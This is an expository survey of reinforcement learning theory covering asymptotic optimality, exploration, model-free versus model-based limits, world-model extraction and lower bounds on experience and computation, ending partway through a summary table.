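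Any exploration schedule fixed in advance can fail in another environment. For example, suppose the only way to a large reward is a door that opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t tries the door 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 time on average while it is open, and it misses every opening with probability 0.29. A schedule that reduces exploration more slowly helps with this door but fails with one that opens more rarely.

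Cohen and colleagues' agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner or *Inq*, explores more when it has more to learn. Like AIXI, it assigns a weight to every computable environment, and it usually takes the action that looks best under those weights. It also considers "expeditions" of every length m, which are m-step plans chosen to change its beliefs as much as possible. At each step, it takes the next action of a given m-step expedition with probability at most 1/(m²(m + 1)), and with a lower probability if it expects to learn little. It never commits to a whole expedition, so it completes one only by choosing to continue at every step.

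Inq's prior contains finite uncertainty, so Inq has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring goes to 0. But that probability can't go to 0 while Inq could still expect to learn a substantial amount from some expedition, because Inq would keep a minimum chance of completing it. Eventually, Inq can accurately predict the results of any course of action within its horizon, so it picks a good one. In the door example, the possibility of a reward keeps its weight until Inq tries the door, so Inq's chance of trying it doesn't shrink from one opening to the next.

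Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon is bounded. A horizon is bounded if, for any percentage of the remaining discount weight below 100%, such as 99%, some fixed number of steps always covers it. Ordinary discounting by a constant factor meets this condition.

Strong asymptotic optimality is therefore impossible only for deterministic agents, at least for bounded horizons. Random choice removes this failure. Inq also escapes the hostile environments because no program can calculate its probabilities.

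### When the agent looks ever further ahead

Lattimore and Hutter also gave a discount function for which they ruled out even weak asymptotic optimality. It gives the reward at step k a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). At step t, half of the remaining weight lies in the next t steps, so the agent looks about 1,000 steps ahead at step 1,000 and about a million at step 1,000,000. This horizon grows without bound, so the theorem about Inq doesn't apply.

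The proof again uses the actions up and down. In the first environment, up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 1/4. Suppose an agent goes down at every step from t to 2t, for infinitely many values of t. For each such t, its average shortfall over the first 2t steps is at least 1/64, so it isn't weakly asymptotically optimal. If the agent makes only finitely many such runs, there is a second environment where a later run would have led to a reward of 1. At every late step in that environment, going down from then on is worth at least 5/8, while the agent's value is at most 1/2. Its shortfall is therefore at least 1/8 at each of these steps, so the average can't go to 0 there either.

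With ordinary discounting, the necessary runs take up far less of the agent's time. Lattimore and Hutter describe a weakly asymptotically optimal agent for this case, in deterministic computable environments. It has a list of all such environments and acts as if the first one that fits its history were true. At each step t, it has a 1/t probability of starting a burst of about log t random actions. These bursts take up only about 100 of the first million steps, but they eventually become longer than any fixed horizon.

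The proof for the far-sighted discount function doesn't cover randomized agents, because it too assumes a single fixed sequence of actions. A randomized agent can even solve the environments used in the proof. For each n, it could divide the stretch of steps from 2^n to 2^(n+1) into blocks and randomly choose before each block whether to go down throughout it. Over time, the blocks become shorter relative to the stretch, and "down" becomes less likely. If both changes are slow enough, the chance of going down for the whole stretch can be 1/n. The agent then never stops having stretches in which it only goes down, while its shortfall in the first environment goes to 0. This construction is not in the paper, and it doesn't show that a randomized agent can succeed in every computable environment.

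Leike and colleagues come closer to a general result with Thompson sampling. Their agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for enough steps to cover nearly all the remaining discount weight, then draws again. They prove that the *expected* shortfall goes to 0 in every computable environment. The proof holds however fast the horizon grows, so it also covers the weights 1/(k(k + 1)).

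*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains the result by sorting the environments the agent might draw into three kinds. If the best policy for the drawn environment is also good in the true one, the agent does well. If the drawn environment predicts more reward than the true one can give, the agent discovers the error by following that policy. If it predicts too little, the agent discovers the error when other draws lead to higher rewards than that environment predicts.

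Cohen and colleagues call this agent weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike and colleagues left open whether it is. The theorem by Leike and colleagues implies that the average shortfall goes to 0 in expectation, whereas weak asymptotic optimality requires it to go to 0 with probability 1. A different agent, BayesExp, which explores in planned bursts, is provably weakly asymptotically optimal in random environments, but the proof requires the horizon to grow more slowly than time, which rules out the weights 1/(k(k + 1)).

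Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because the agent commits to each plan it draws. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the agent infinitely often starts a two-step detour that has no reward at the end. After the first step it would do better to turn back, but it continues with the plan. With γ = 0.9, its shortfall is at least 0.045 each time.

### What the guarantee is worth

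Asymptotic optimality doesn't limit how much reward an agent loses while learning. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit in which one arm is known to give a reward of 1 − ε, one of n other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, a Bayesian agent that always pulls the known arm has a regret of 1 after 1,000 pulls. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms before it finds the best one, so its regret is about 500.

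If agents can recover from their mistakes and the discounting meets some conditions, the guarantee does limit regret in the long run. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's regret per step then goes to 0.

If an agent can't recover from its mistakes, it can meet the standard by ruining itself, like the agent that went through the wrong one of two doors. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by the three researchers who designed Inq, proves that asymptotically optimal agents tend to end up ruined like this.

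The theorem assumes "No Heaven", meaning that in the true environment the agent's value never approaches 1, as it would if rewards stayed near the maximum forever. Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything. If it tried a plan only seven times in some recurring situation, another computable environment might be identical except that the eighth try leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent's history would fit both environments, so if it never tried the plan again, its value in the second would stay well below the optimum. So it must try the plan infinitely often. The argument requires only that a program can recognize the situation and carry out the plan.

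Suppose that one of these plans has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time. The agent's chance of surviving 10,000 tries is then at most about 1 in 22,000, and its chance of surviving endless tries is 0. With probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or incapacitated, which is the paper's term for losing access to reliable ways of destroying itself. A similar theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents if the opportunities for destruction make up a lasting fraction of all steps. For Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, the conclusion holds even without the No Heaven assumption.

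The word "incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases, such as an agent whose chance of destroying itself at each opportunity falls steadily towards 0, perhaps because it has made its surroundings safer. The paper argues that a person or an advanced machine with no way to destroy itself has normally lost a great deal of other power, and gives the example of mental hospitals, where even a pen can be dangerous. It concedes that the word wouldn't suit a chess program. Under the theorem, the destruction could come after any length of time.

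Still, the result makes AIXI's failure to explore look more sensible. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He never tried it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. The paper describes AIXI's decision to stop exploring as reasonable when further exploration isn't worth the risk.

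The researchers propose an alternative agent called *Mentee*, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human. Mentee normally takes the action that looks best under its own beliefs. Sometimes it lets the mentor choose instead, more often when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's policy. If Mentee's horizon is bounded, its performance in the limit is at least as good as the mentor's, and its probability of letting the mentor choose goes to 0. The mentor needn't be an expert. In a simple simulated environment with permanent traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents tested.

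Mentee is guaranteed only to match its mentor, which is a weaker guarantee than asymptotic optimality. Its safety also depends on knowledge from outside the agent. A mentor who knows which of two doors is right can help Mentee in a way no learning rule could, but a reckless mentor could lead it into a trap.

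## Do agents without a model of the world fail where others succeed?

The agents that succeeded in the limit, such as Inq and Thompson sampling, all weigh explicit models of their environment. DQN and many other practical agents are *model-free*, meaning they never predict how the environment will respond to an action. Recent results seem to conflict on whether this matters. One group proves that model-free methods take exponentially long on problems that a simple method solves quickly. Another describes a model-free agent that gets as close as we like to optimal performance in the limit. A third concludes that there is "no model-free path to general agents".

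### Scoring a state without examining it

Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne prove the first of these results in *A Limitation on Black-Box Dynamics Approaches to Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They describe the construction in their 2023 preprint, *Efficiency Separation between RL Methods*.

One problem from their family has 22 steps per episode. The environment first sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On the left, the agent's actions have no effect, and it ends in a rewarding state with probability 1/3 and a worthless one otherwise. On the right, it makes 20 choices between 0 and 1, and a hidden string b of 20 digits determines which choices are correct. The end state then shows a pair of marks for each choice, (1, 0) if the choice matched b and (0, 1) if it didn't. The only rewarding end state shows (1, 0) for every choice, and it is the same state that gives the reward on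 the left.

Random choices on the right succeed once in 1,048,576 attempts, as in the 20-state chain. Unlike in the chain, the agent gets no sign of a mistake until the end, when the marks show which choices were wrong.

Pinon and colleagues' theorem covers methods that can only score the state an action leads to, using functions such as value estimates, and never examine the state itself. They learn these functions from the previous state, the action, the reward, and the score of the next state. The functions must also treat all coordinates of a state alike, so that none has a special meaning from the start. Q-learning fits this description because it updates an estimate using only the reward and the estimated value of the new state. Policy-gradient methods fit it too.

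Some methods that have a model also fail where others succeed. The class includes methods that can return to any state they have met and try other actions from there, as tree search does. AlphaZero, the program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, is therefore in the class. It has a perfect model of each game's rules, but uses it as a black box that produces new positions to score.

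Swapping the two marks in one pair turns one end state on the right into another. The method's data can't distinguish the two marks, because both are 0 in every state the method has left. The scoring functions must therefore give all 1,048,576 end states on the right the same score, and only the reward distinguishes the correct one. The left side doesn't help, because it works the same way whatever b is, so the method has to search blindly. If its number of interactions grows more slowly than 2^H, where H is the number of steps in an episode, then for some problem in the family it returns a suboptimal policy with probability at least 1/3.

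A simple *goal-conditioned* method, which chooses actions to reach a specified goal, avoids the search. It begins with, say, 1,000 episodes of random actions. About 167 of these end in the rewarding state on the left, so the method takes that state as its goal. It then learns to use an episode's end state to predict each action it took. In the 500 or so episodes on the right, the third choice always equals the second mark in the third pair if the third digit of b is 0, and the first mark if it is 1. Once the method has found the matching mark for every choice, it looks up the actions that go with the goal, which give b. The number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with the number of steps.

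Pinon and colleagues also tested a neural-network version of the goal-conditioned method. They gave it 1,000 episodes, and gave PPO and a form of Q-learning 50,000 each. As the episodes became longer, the two model-free methods soon failed, while the goal-conditioned method kept succeeding at much greater lengths.

This is a claim about a design. The theorem shows that each method in the class fails on some problem in the family within the budget, but no single problem makes every method fail, since a method may happen to start with the right b.

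Having a model in the usual sense doesn't determine whether an agent is in the class either. AlphaZero has one and is still in the class, while the goal-conditioned method is outside it but never predicts what the environment will do next. That method uses an *inverse dynamics model*, which works back from an outcome to the action that produced it. Pinon and colleagues list other methods outside the class, including planners that use an explicit description of the dynamics and methods that learn a smooth model and use it to calculate how a small change in each action would change the result. All of these methods use information about how actions produce states, which a score leaves out.

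### Failures that rule out one combination at a time

An agent can know the dynamics completely and still learn too little from its failures. *Theoretical Barriers in Bellman-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2025) shows this with logic puzzles in which the agent sets variables to true or false, one at a time, to satisfy a list of conditions. It gets a reward of 1 if the finished assignment satisfies them all. The agent has nothing to discover about the dynamics, because each choice is just added to the list of earlier ones.

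The agent has to learn which partial assignments can still lead to a solution. A partial assignment has a value of 1 if it can and 0 if it can't. The *Bellman equation* requires this value to equal the higher value of the partial assignment's two continuations. The agent starts with a set of candidate value functions and favours choices to which more of the candidates assign a value of 1. After each failed attempt, it discards every candidate that violates the equation at a partial assignment the agent visited.

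Pinon and colleagues combine K independent puzzles into one and put the first variable of each puzzle at the front. Each puzzle has a solution for only one value of its first variable, and the agent's candidates don't favour that value. Under the theorem's assumptions, every candidate gives the value 1 to exactly one combination of the K opening choices. A failed attempt can therefore contradict only the candidates that gave the value 1 to the combination just tried. The agent rules out at most one combination per attempt, so it needs at least 2^(K−1) attempts on average, or 524,288 for 20 puzzles.

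A standard logic solver learns more because it looks at which conditions clashed. It deduces "y or z" from "x or y" and "not x or z", and keeps such deductions for later attempts. No condition links two puzzles, so each deduction concerns only one puzzle, and the solver can settle the opening choices separately. Pinon and colleagues prove that combining the puzzles doesn't make the problem intractable for such a solver, even if it must set the variables in the same order as the agent.

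Goal-conditioned learning doesn't always help here. *Hindsight Experience Replay* treats states the agent happened to reach as if they had been its goals, and learns to reach them. In these puzzles, an attempt passes through partial assignments and ends in "true" or "false". It is obvious which partial assignments lead to which others, and learning to reach "false" doesn't help with reaching "true". Pinon and colleagues prove the same lower bound for a version of this method. They note that more abstract goals might avoid the problem, and "solve the third puzzle" would presumably be such a goal.

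Both proofs concern agents that learn by eliminating candidate functions, which is not how deep networks learn. The theorems don't establish that the weakness extends to DQN, actor-critic methods and AlphaZero, though Pinon and colleagues believe it does. The difficulty of the puzzles also depends on the agent's starting candidates, since an agent that initially favoured the right opening choices could succeed quickly.

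### Predicting returns instead of observations

The second result, from *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), concerns an agent called Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI). The paper calls AIQI the first model-free agent proven to be nearly optimal in general environments in the limit of unlimited time.

AIQI weighs hypotheses about how much reward it will collect, rather than about how the environment will respond, as AIXI does. Given the history and a possible next action, each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. AIQI updates the weights of these hypotheses by Bayes' rule, averages their predictions, and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. With a small fixed probability τ, it instead picks an action at random.

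The agent can't check a prediction about the next H steps until those steps are over. AIQI therefore keeps N separate records, each with the returns from only every N-th step. If H is 3 and N is 5, AIQI predicts the return from step 21 using the record with the returns from steps 1, 6, 11 and 16. The latest of these depends on the rewards at steps 16 to 18, which AIQI has already received.

Kim and Lee show how to set AIQI's parameters so that, with probability 1, its shortfall from the best policy eventually stays at or below any chosen margin ε. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, their formulas give H = 917, N of at least 1,307, M of at least 10,000 and τ of at most 0.0001. With τ at 0.0001, AIQI makes a random choice about once in 10,000 steps, forever.

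The proof depends on permanent exploration, which gives every plan of a given length a fixed chance of happening, so the predictions can't stay wrong about its results. But because the exploration never stops, AIQI's shortfall need not go to 0, whereas Inq's does. The guarantee also puts no limit on how long learning takes. In the environment with a reward behind 29 consecutive moves down, if AIQI with these settings has come to prefer up, the probability that it makes 29 random moves down starting at a given step is about 2 × 10^−125.

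The theorem also requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that the hypotheses must include the correct probabilities for AIQI's returns in the true environment. This is demanding because those returns depend on AIQI's policy, which depends on the hypotheses, so the set must contain an accurate description of an agent that uses that same set. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a *reflective oracle*, which can also answer questions about programs that consult it. No ordinary program could meet it for every computable environment, because AIQI would then be a computable agent that did well in all of them, and every computable agent fails in some hostile environment.

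AIQI may also lack a property of AIXI called *self-optimization*. Suppose AIXI takes over from another agent. If some policy is sure to approach optimal behaviour from the histories that agent leaves, AIXI does too. AIQI might not, because the returns in those histories reflect the other agent's choices.

For example, suppose each episode offers a choice between a sure reward of 0.4 and a room with two buttons, one of which gives 1 and the other 0. The previous agent pressed the good button on only 10% of its visits, so entering the room earned it 0.1 on average. AIXI learns what each button does, so it enters and presses the good one. AIQI expects 0.1 from entering the room, so it takes the 0.4. Kim and Lee prove that such failures occur in some class of environments for any exploration rate. These failures occur on histories that another policy produced, so they don't contradict the guarantee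 for AIQI's own experience.

The same method of proof also works for a version of *Self-AIXI*, an agent that does model its environment but doesn't plan. This version explores at random in the same way, and the proof again assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the truth. Exploration and a rich enough set of hypotheses seem to matter more for the guarantee than whether the hypotheses describe observations or returns.

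### Reading a model out of a policy

The third result is from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which studies agents that receive goals instead of rewards. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

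The theorem assumes a finite environment whose state the agent can see and whose rules never change. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and it must choose its actions deterministically. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Anyone who can put goals to the agent and see its choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

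√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The table shows what this formula gives for various agents.

| Depth n | Failure rate δ | True probability P | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.015 |

Even an agent that usually fails must encode accurate probabilities if its goals are deep enough. But in the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability, so an agent can do well on deep goals without encoding the rarer events.

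The extraction works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often pushing a door opens it, and the true probability is 0.3. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can raise its left arm, then push the door ten times and have it open at most r times. Or it can raise its right arm, then push the door ten times and have it open more than r times. The arm it raises shows which outcome it considers more likely.

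For r = 2, "at most" succeeds with probability 0.38 and "more than" with 0.62, so an optimal agent raises its right arm. For r = 3, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, so it raises its left arm. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 50% could switch anywhere from r = 2 to r = 4, so the estimate could range from 0.2 to 0.4. We can make the estimate without anyone pushing the door, because we need only the agent's first action for each goal.

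Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average. Their average error shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall was at most 4%.

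The theorem doesn't apply to agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent has to pick the action most likely to succeed, but doesn't have to estimate how likely that is. If one button works 90% of the time and another 60%, it presses the first, and would do the same if the figures were 30% and 20%. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for goals of depth 1. For deeper goals, its result assumes only good average performance on a set of test goals, whereas the original theorem assumes a limit on the failure rate for every goal.

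Random choice let agents escape the proof against strong asymptotic optimality, but it helps them less here. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise, and then keeps pushing the door, wins exactly half of its bets. For every r, that is at least half of the best possible rate, but the agent's choices reveal nothing about the door. The paper also extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe, a case Richens and colleagues had left open.

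The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the agent is competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent falls well short of the best possible success rate on every goal in some set, there is a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would be nearly optimal. Good results in one small environment therefore don't show that the extraction can be trusted with any agent that violates the assumptions.

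Offering the agent these bets is close to asking it for the probability. An agent that always bets well must have the answer somewhere in its policy, but it needn't have a separate component that predicts the next state. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent learned anything, although they claim in their abstract that it does, because a policy written by someone who already knew the environment would pass the same test. "Contain" is therefore more accurate than "need" in the title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), if "need" suggests that designers must build a model in.

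The theorem supports the claim that if the available data don't determine the probabilities accurately, no learner can reliably achieve a low failure rate on deep goals, whether or not it builds an explicit model.

### What counts as a model

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that people use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing one. Much of the apparent conflict comes from these different uses. Kim and Lee call AIQI model-free because no part of it predicts observations, while Richens and colleagues say that an agent contains a model if its policy determines the transition probabilities. An agent can therefore be model-free by the first definition and still contain a model by the second.

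AIQI could be an example. Suppose its environment announces a new goal at the start of each episode, and one goal is to have the door open on the next push. If success is the only source of reward, the return that AIQI predicts for pushing is proportional to the probability that the door opens. An agent that predicts its returns accurately for enough goals has, in effect, a model of its environment.

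The goal-conditioned method that found the hidden string b contains a model in the same way. If we ask it for an end state whose third pair is (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), it reverses its third choice. By changing one pair at a time, we can learn which choice produces which mark and reconstruct how the right side works. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't formally cover this case, because the episodes end and the agent can't return to earlier states. It also doesn't cover the Q-learning agent that failed on the same problem, because that agent pursues a single fixed reward and we can't give it other goals.

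AIQI's guarantee is also compatible with the exponential lower bound, which Pinon and colleagues place on the number of interactions, because Kim and Lee set no limit on that number. The bound may not even apply to AIQI, because AIQI's predictions can draw on the whole history, including the marks in earlier end states. But Kim and Lee's theorem doesn't show that AIQI would find b any sooner than blind search does.

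## How much experience and computation must any agent spend?

In the problem with the hidden string b, one method avoids a blind search by using the marks given at the end of each episode. If the environment gave no marks, every agent, whatever its design, would have to search blindly.

### A lock that gives no sign of progress

Suppose a lock has a code of 20 binary digits. On each attempt the agent enters 20 digits, and the lock either opens, for a reward of 1, or stays shut. If the code is random, every agent needs at least about 524,000 attempts on average to open it.

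This is because every failed attempt gives the agent the same feedback. Until the lock opens, the agent learns only that the codes it has tried are wrong, so we could write down its whole list of attempts in advance if we knew the outcomes of any random choices it makes. The best list contains each of the 1,048,576 codes once. A randomly chosen correct code is equally likely to be anywhere on that list, so no order is better than any other. Memory helps a little, because an agent that guesses at random and forgets its failures needs about twice as many attempts on average.

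The 20-state chain also required 20 right choices in a row, but a recording agent could see where it went wrong, so it needed at most 21 episodes. If the lock showed how many digits were right, an agent could open it within 21 attempts by changing one digit at a time.

If someone tells an agent the code to the lock with 10,000 combinations, the agent needs only one attempt, so the bound applies only to what an agent must learn from experience.

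*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves a general version. With A actions and T steps per episode, every learning algorithm needs at least T(⌈A^T/2⌉ − 1) steps in some deterministic MDP to have an even chance of finding the best policy. The paper also shows that one more episode is always enough. For the lock, both figures are about 10.5 million steps.

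### Telling two nearly identical environments apart

When outcomes are random, finding the best action isn't enough, because the agent must also recognize that it is the best. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, work out what this costs. Suppose an MDP has S states, A actions and H steps per episode, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and its rules may vary from step to step. A learner must return a policy within ε of the best total reward per episode, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, in every such MDP. Then, under mild conditions on these numbers, there is an MDP where it needs on average at least

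H³SA · ln(1/δ) / (3456ε²)

episodes. With 114 states, 10 actions, 100 steps, a margin of 1 point and 99% confidence, this comes to about 1.5 million episodes, or 150 million steps. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

The proof uses a set of nearly identical environments. With the numbers above, the agent starts in a waiting room and chooses one of 33 times to leave. It walks through a branching corridor to one of 100 doors, where it takes one of 10 actions. It then lands in either a good state, which gives 1 point of reward on each of the last 64 steps, or a bad state, which gives none. In the reference environment, the chance of landing in the good state is always 50%. Each of the other environments has one special combination of time, door and action that raises the chance to about 53%. Using that combination earns 34 points per episode on average, and any other earns 32. A policy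 within 1 point of the best must therefore use the special combination more than half the time.

The agent's experience in the reference environment and in any one of the others can differ only in the results of one combination. In the other environment, the agent must return a policy that favours this combination. In the reference environment, it can't favour every combination at once, so it must usually return a different policy. To tell the two environments apart, it must try the combination often enough to distinguish 50% from 53%, which takes at least about 1,000 tries. The same argument applies to all 33,000 combinations, so the agent needs about 33 million episodes in the reference environment. The published formula gives a smaller number because the proof rounds down several times for simplicity.

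Every policy is equally good in the reference environment, so an agent that stopped immediately would be correct there but wrong in most of the other environments.

Known methods come close to these limits. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues name an algorithm, BPI-UCBVI, whose number of episodes grows at the same rate as their bound. Regret has a similar bound. For any learner, some MDP makes regret over T steps grow at least as fast as √(H²SAT), and several recent algorithms match this rate, according to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026). No new design can do much better across all finite MDPs of a given size, so an agent that needs far less experience must have some advantage on the particular tasks it faces.

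### When there are too many states to visit

These bounds grow with the number of states, which is often enormous. A machine with 300 switches has 2^300 possible states, or about 10^90. The chain has only 20 states, but the lock has over a million because its state must record all the digits entered so far.

An agent facing so many states needs function approximation, and one might hope that a good description of each state and action is enough. Suppose the agent gets d numerical features for each state and action, and the value of an action under the best policy is a weighted sum of those features. The agent then has only d weights to learn, however many states there are.

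*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that even when the optimal action-value function is linear in the agent's features, the experience needed in the worst case still grows exponentially with the number of features or the length of the episode, whichever is smaller. This is true even with a simulator that lets the agent try any action in any state.

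The construction hides one special action among exponentially many. A d-dimensional space can hold only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but exponentially many at nearly right angles. Each action's features are one of these nearly perpendicular directions, and the correct weights are the special action's direction. Trying any other action therefore reveals almost nothing about which action is special. At the end of an episode, the special action is better by only an exponentially small amount, so noise in the rewards hides the difference.

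Even without this tiny difference, an agent that has to play through each episode from the start may need exponentially much experience. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows this for problems where the best action in every state is better than the rest by at least a fixed amount. A simulator makes these problems tractable.

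In their example, every action except the special one has at least a 1/2 chance of ending the useful part of the episode. The agent can learn which action is special only by happening to take it or by surviving to the last step, where the rewards depend on the hidden weights. The chance of surviving 20 moves without the special action is at most about one in a million. A simulator lets the agent go straight to the last step and work out the weights from about as many queries as there are features.

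The growth is exponential but starts slowly. In Wang and colleagues' construction, d features allow about e^(d/288) actions, so hiding the special action among a million takes about 4,000 features.

Both papers list further assumptions that avoid the exponential cost.

| What holds, besides linear best action values | Experience needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Nothing else, with or without a simulator | Exponential |
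| A clear gap between the best action and the rest, with a simulator | Polynomial |
| The same gap, without a simulator | Exponential |
| The same gap, without a simulator, if the policy's losses don't vary too much between states | Polynomial |
| The same gap, without a simulator, if the features rarely take extreme values | Polynomial |
| Deterministic rewards and transitions | Polynomial |
| Action values that are linear for every policy, with a simulator | Polynomial |

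In the last row, the features must describe both the best policy and bad ones. Both constructions also need exponentially many actions, and Wang and colleagues left open whether the same result holds with only a few.

Like the locks, these environments form a family, and an agent with the right special action built in needs no experience.

### Planning with complete knowledge of the rules

The lock requires a lot of experience but hardly any computation. Other tasks require a lot of computation but no experience, because the agent knows all the rules.

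If the agent can always see the state, it can plan by working backwards from the last step, which takes time that grows only polynomially with the number of states. In a POMDP, where the agent can't always see the state, the best action may depend on the whole history, and the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in POMDPs over a limited number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A fast method for any PSPACE-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

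Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a POMDP. The puzzle has a row of switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is on or switch 8 is off". The agent sets the first switch, a coin toss sets the second, and so on in alternation. At the start, the environment picks one condition at random, and it gives a reward at the end only if the switches satisfy that condition. The agent doesn't observe which condition was picked, so it can guarantee the reward only by satisfying all of them, whatever the coin tosses turn out to be. Deciding whether this is possible is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The POMDP is small because its state only has to record the hidden condition, the current switch and whether the condition is already satisfied.

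Planning can even be *undecidable* if there is no limit on the number of steps. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program, however much time and memory it has, can always decide whether some plan reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. If rewards are discounted, a program can still calculate the best value to within any chosen margin.

These results apply to programs that must handle every POMDP of a given kind. For any single POMDP, there is a program with the right answer hard-coded.

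### Is reinforcement learning harder than prediction?

Neural networks are good at prediction tasks such as recognizing what is in a photograph, although theory suggests that learning to predict is intractable in the worst case. A proof that reinforcement learning is hard may therefore be unconvincing if the difficulty comes only from prediction. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, ask whether reinforcement learning would still be hard if prediction were easy.

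In a *block MDP*, the agent sees a rich observation, such as an image, that comes from one of a small number of hidden states. Each observation can come from only one hidden state, so an agent that could decode the observations would face an ordinary small MDP. The agent knows a set of possible decoding rules but not which one is right. It doesn't need much experience, since the number of episodes grows only with the size of the small MDP and the logarithm of the number of rules. But checking each rule in turn takes far too long if the rules are, say, all the neural networks of a certain size.

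The prediction problem here is *regression*. The learner gets observations with labels that depend on the hidden state, and must predict the average label for new observations.

Golowich and colleagues' simplest example has two hidden states, 0 and 1, and two steps. The first hidden state is random, and the agent's action either keeps it or flips it. To be sure of reaching state 0 at the second step, the agent must work out the first hidden state from its observation. Each observation contains a string of random bits and a clue. The clue indicates whether the number of 1s at certain secret positions is odd or even, but it is reversed if the hidden state is 1. Noise also makes the clue wrong almost half the time. The observation also includes an encrypted copy of the hidden state, so it determines the state, but decrypting the copy requires knowing the secret positions.

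Suppose the clue is right 51% of the time. A learner with accurate labels for the hidden state can undo the reversals and get clues about the secret positions that are still right 51% of the time. A reinforcement learning agent has no such labels, but it can combine the two observations from an episode so that the hidden state cancels out. This also combines their noise, so the result is right only 50.02% of the time (0.51² + 0.49² = 0.5002).

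Recovering the secret from such clues is a cryptography problem called *learning parities with noise*. Golowich and colleagues assume that, as the clues get weaker, the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of the weakness. Under this assumption, the agent's task takes much longer than the predictor's. This example shows only that a strict form of exploration is harder than regression, because random actions already reach each state half the time. Their main theorem uses longer episodes and gives families of block MDPs where finding ways to reach all the hidden states takes longer than regression by more than any fixed polynomial factor.

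A second theorem covers agents that pursue a reward and can call a ready-made regression program. If sufficiently strong encryption exists, there are block MDPs where such an agent needs either exponential time or exponentially accurate regression. The program doesn't help because the agent can't find any informative labels to give it. Every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same mix of hidden states, so the agent learns nothing by comparing sequences.

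Regression is enough in some easier cases, such as when episodes last only one step, transitions between hidden states are deterministic, or the data already cover all the states. In each case, the agent can collect useful data without first decoding what it sees.

*Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) shows that, under a mild condition, a program for *two-context regression* is both necessary and sufficient for efficient exploration in block MDPs. In two-context regression, the learner predicts a label from a pair of observations instead of one. An agent could use this to predict whether one observation is likely to follow another, or which action led from the first to the second. If the agent can return to any observation it has seen, ordinary regression is enough. For *low-rank MDPs*, a broader class, the paper gives cryptographic evidence that the corresponding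 form of ordinary regression isn't enough, even if the agent can return to earlier observations.

These limits don't all rest on the same foundations.

| Result | What it limits | What it assumes without proof |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds for the lock, finite MDPs and linear features | Experience | Nothing |
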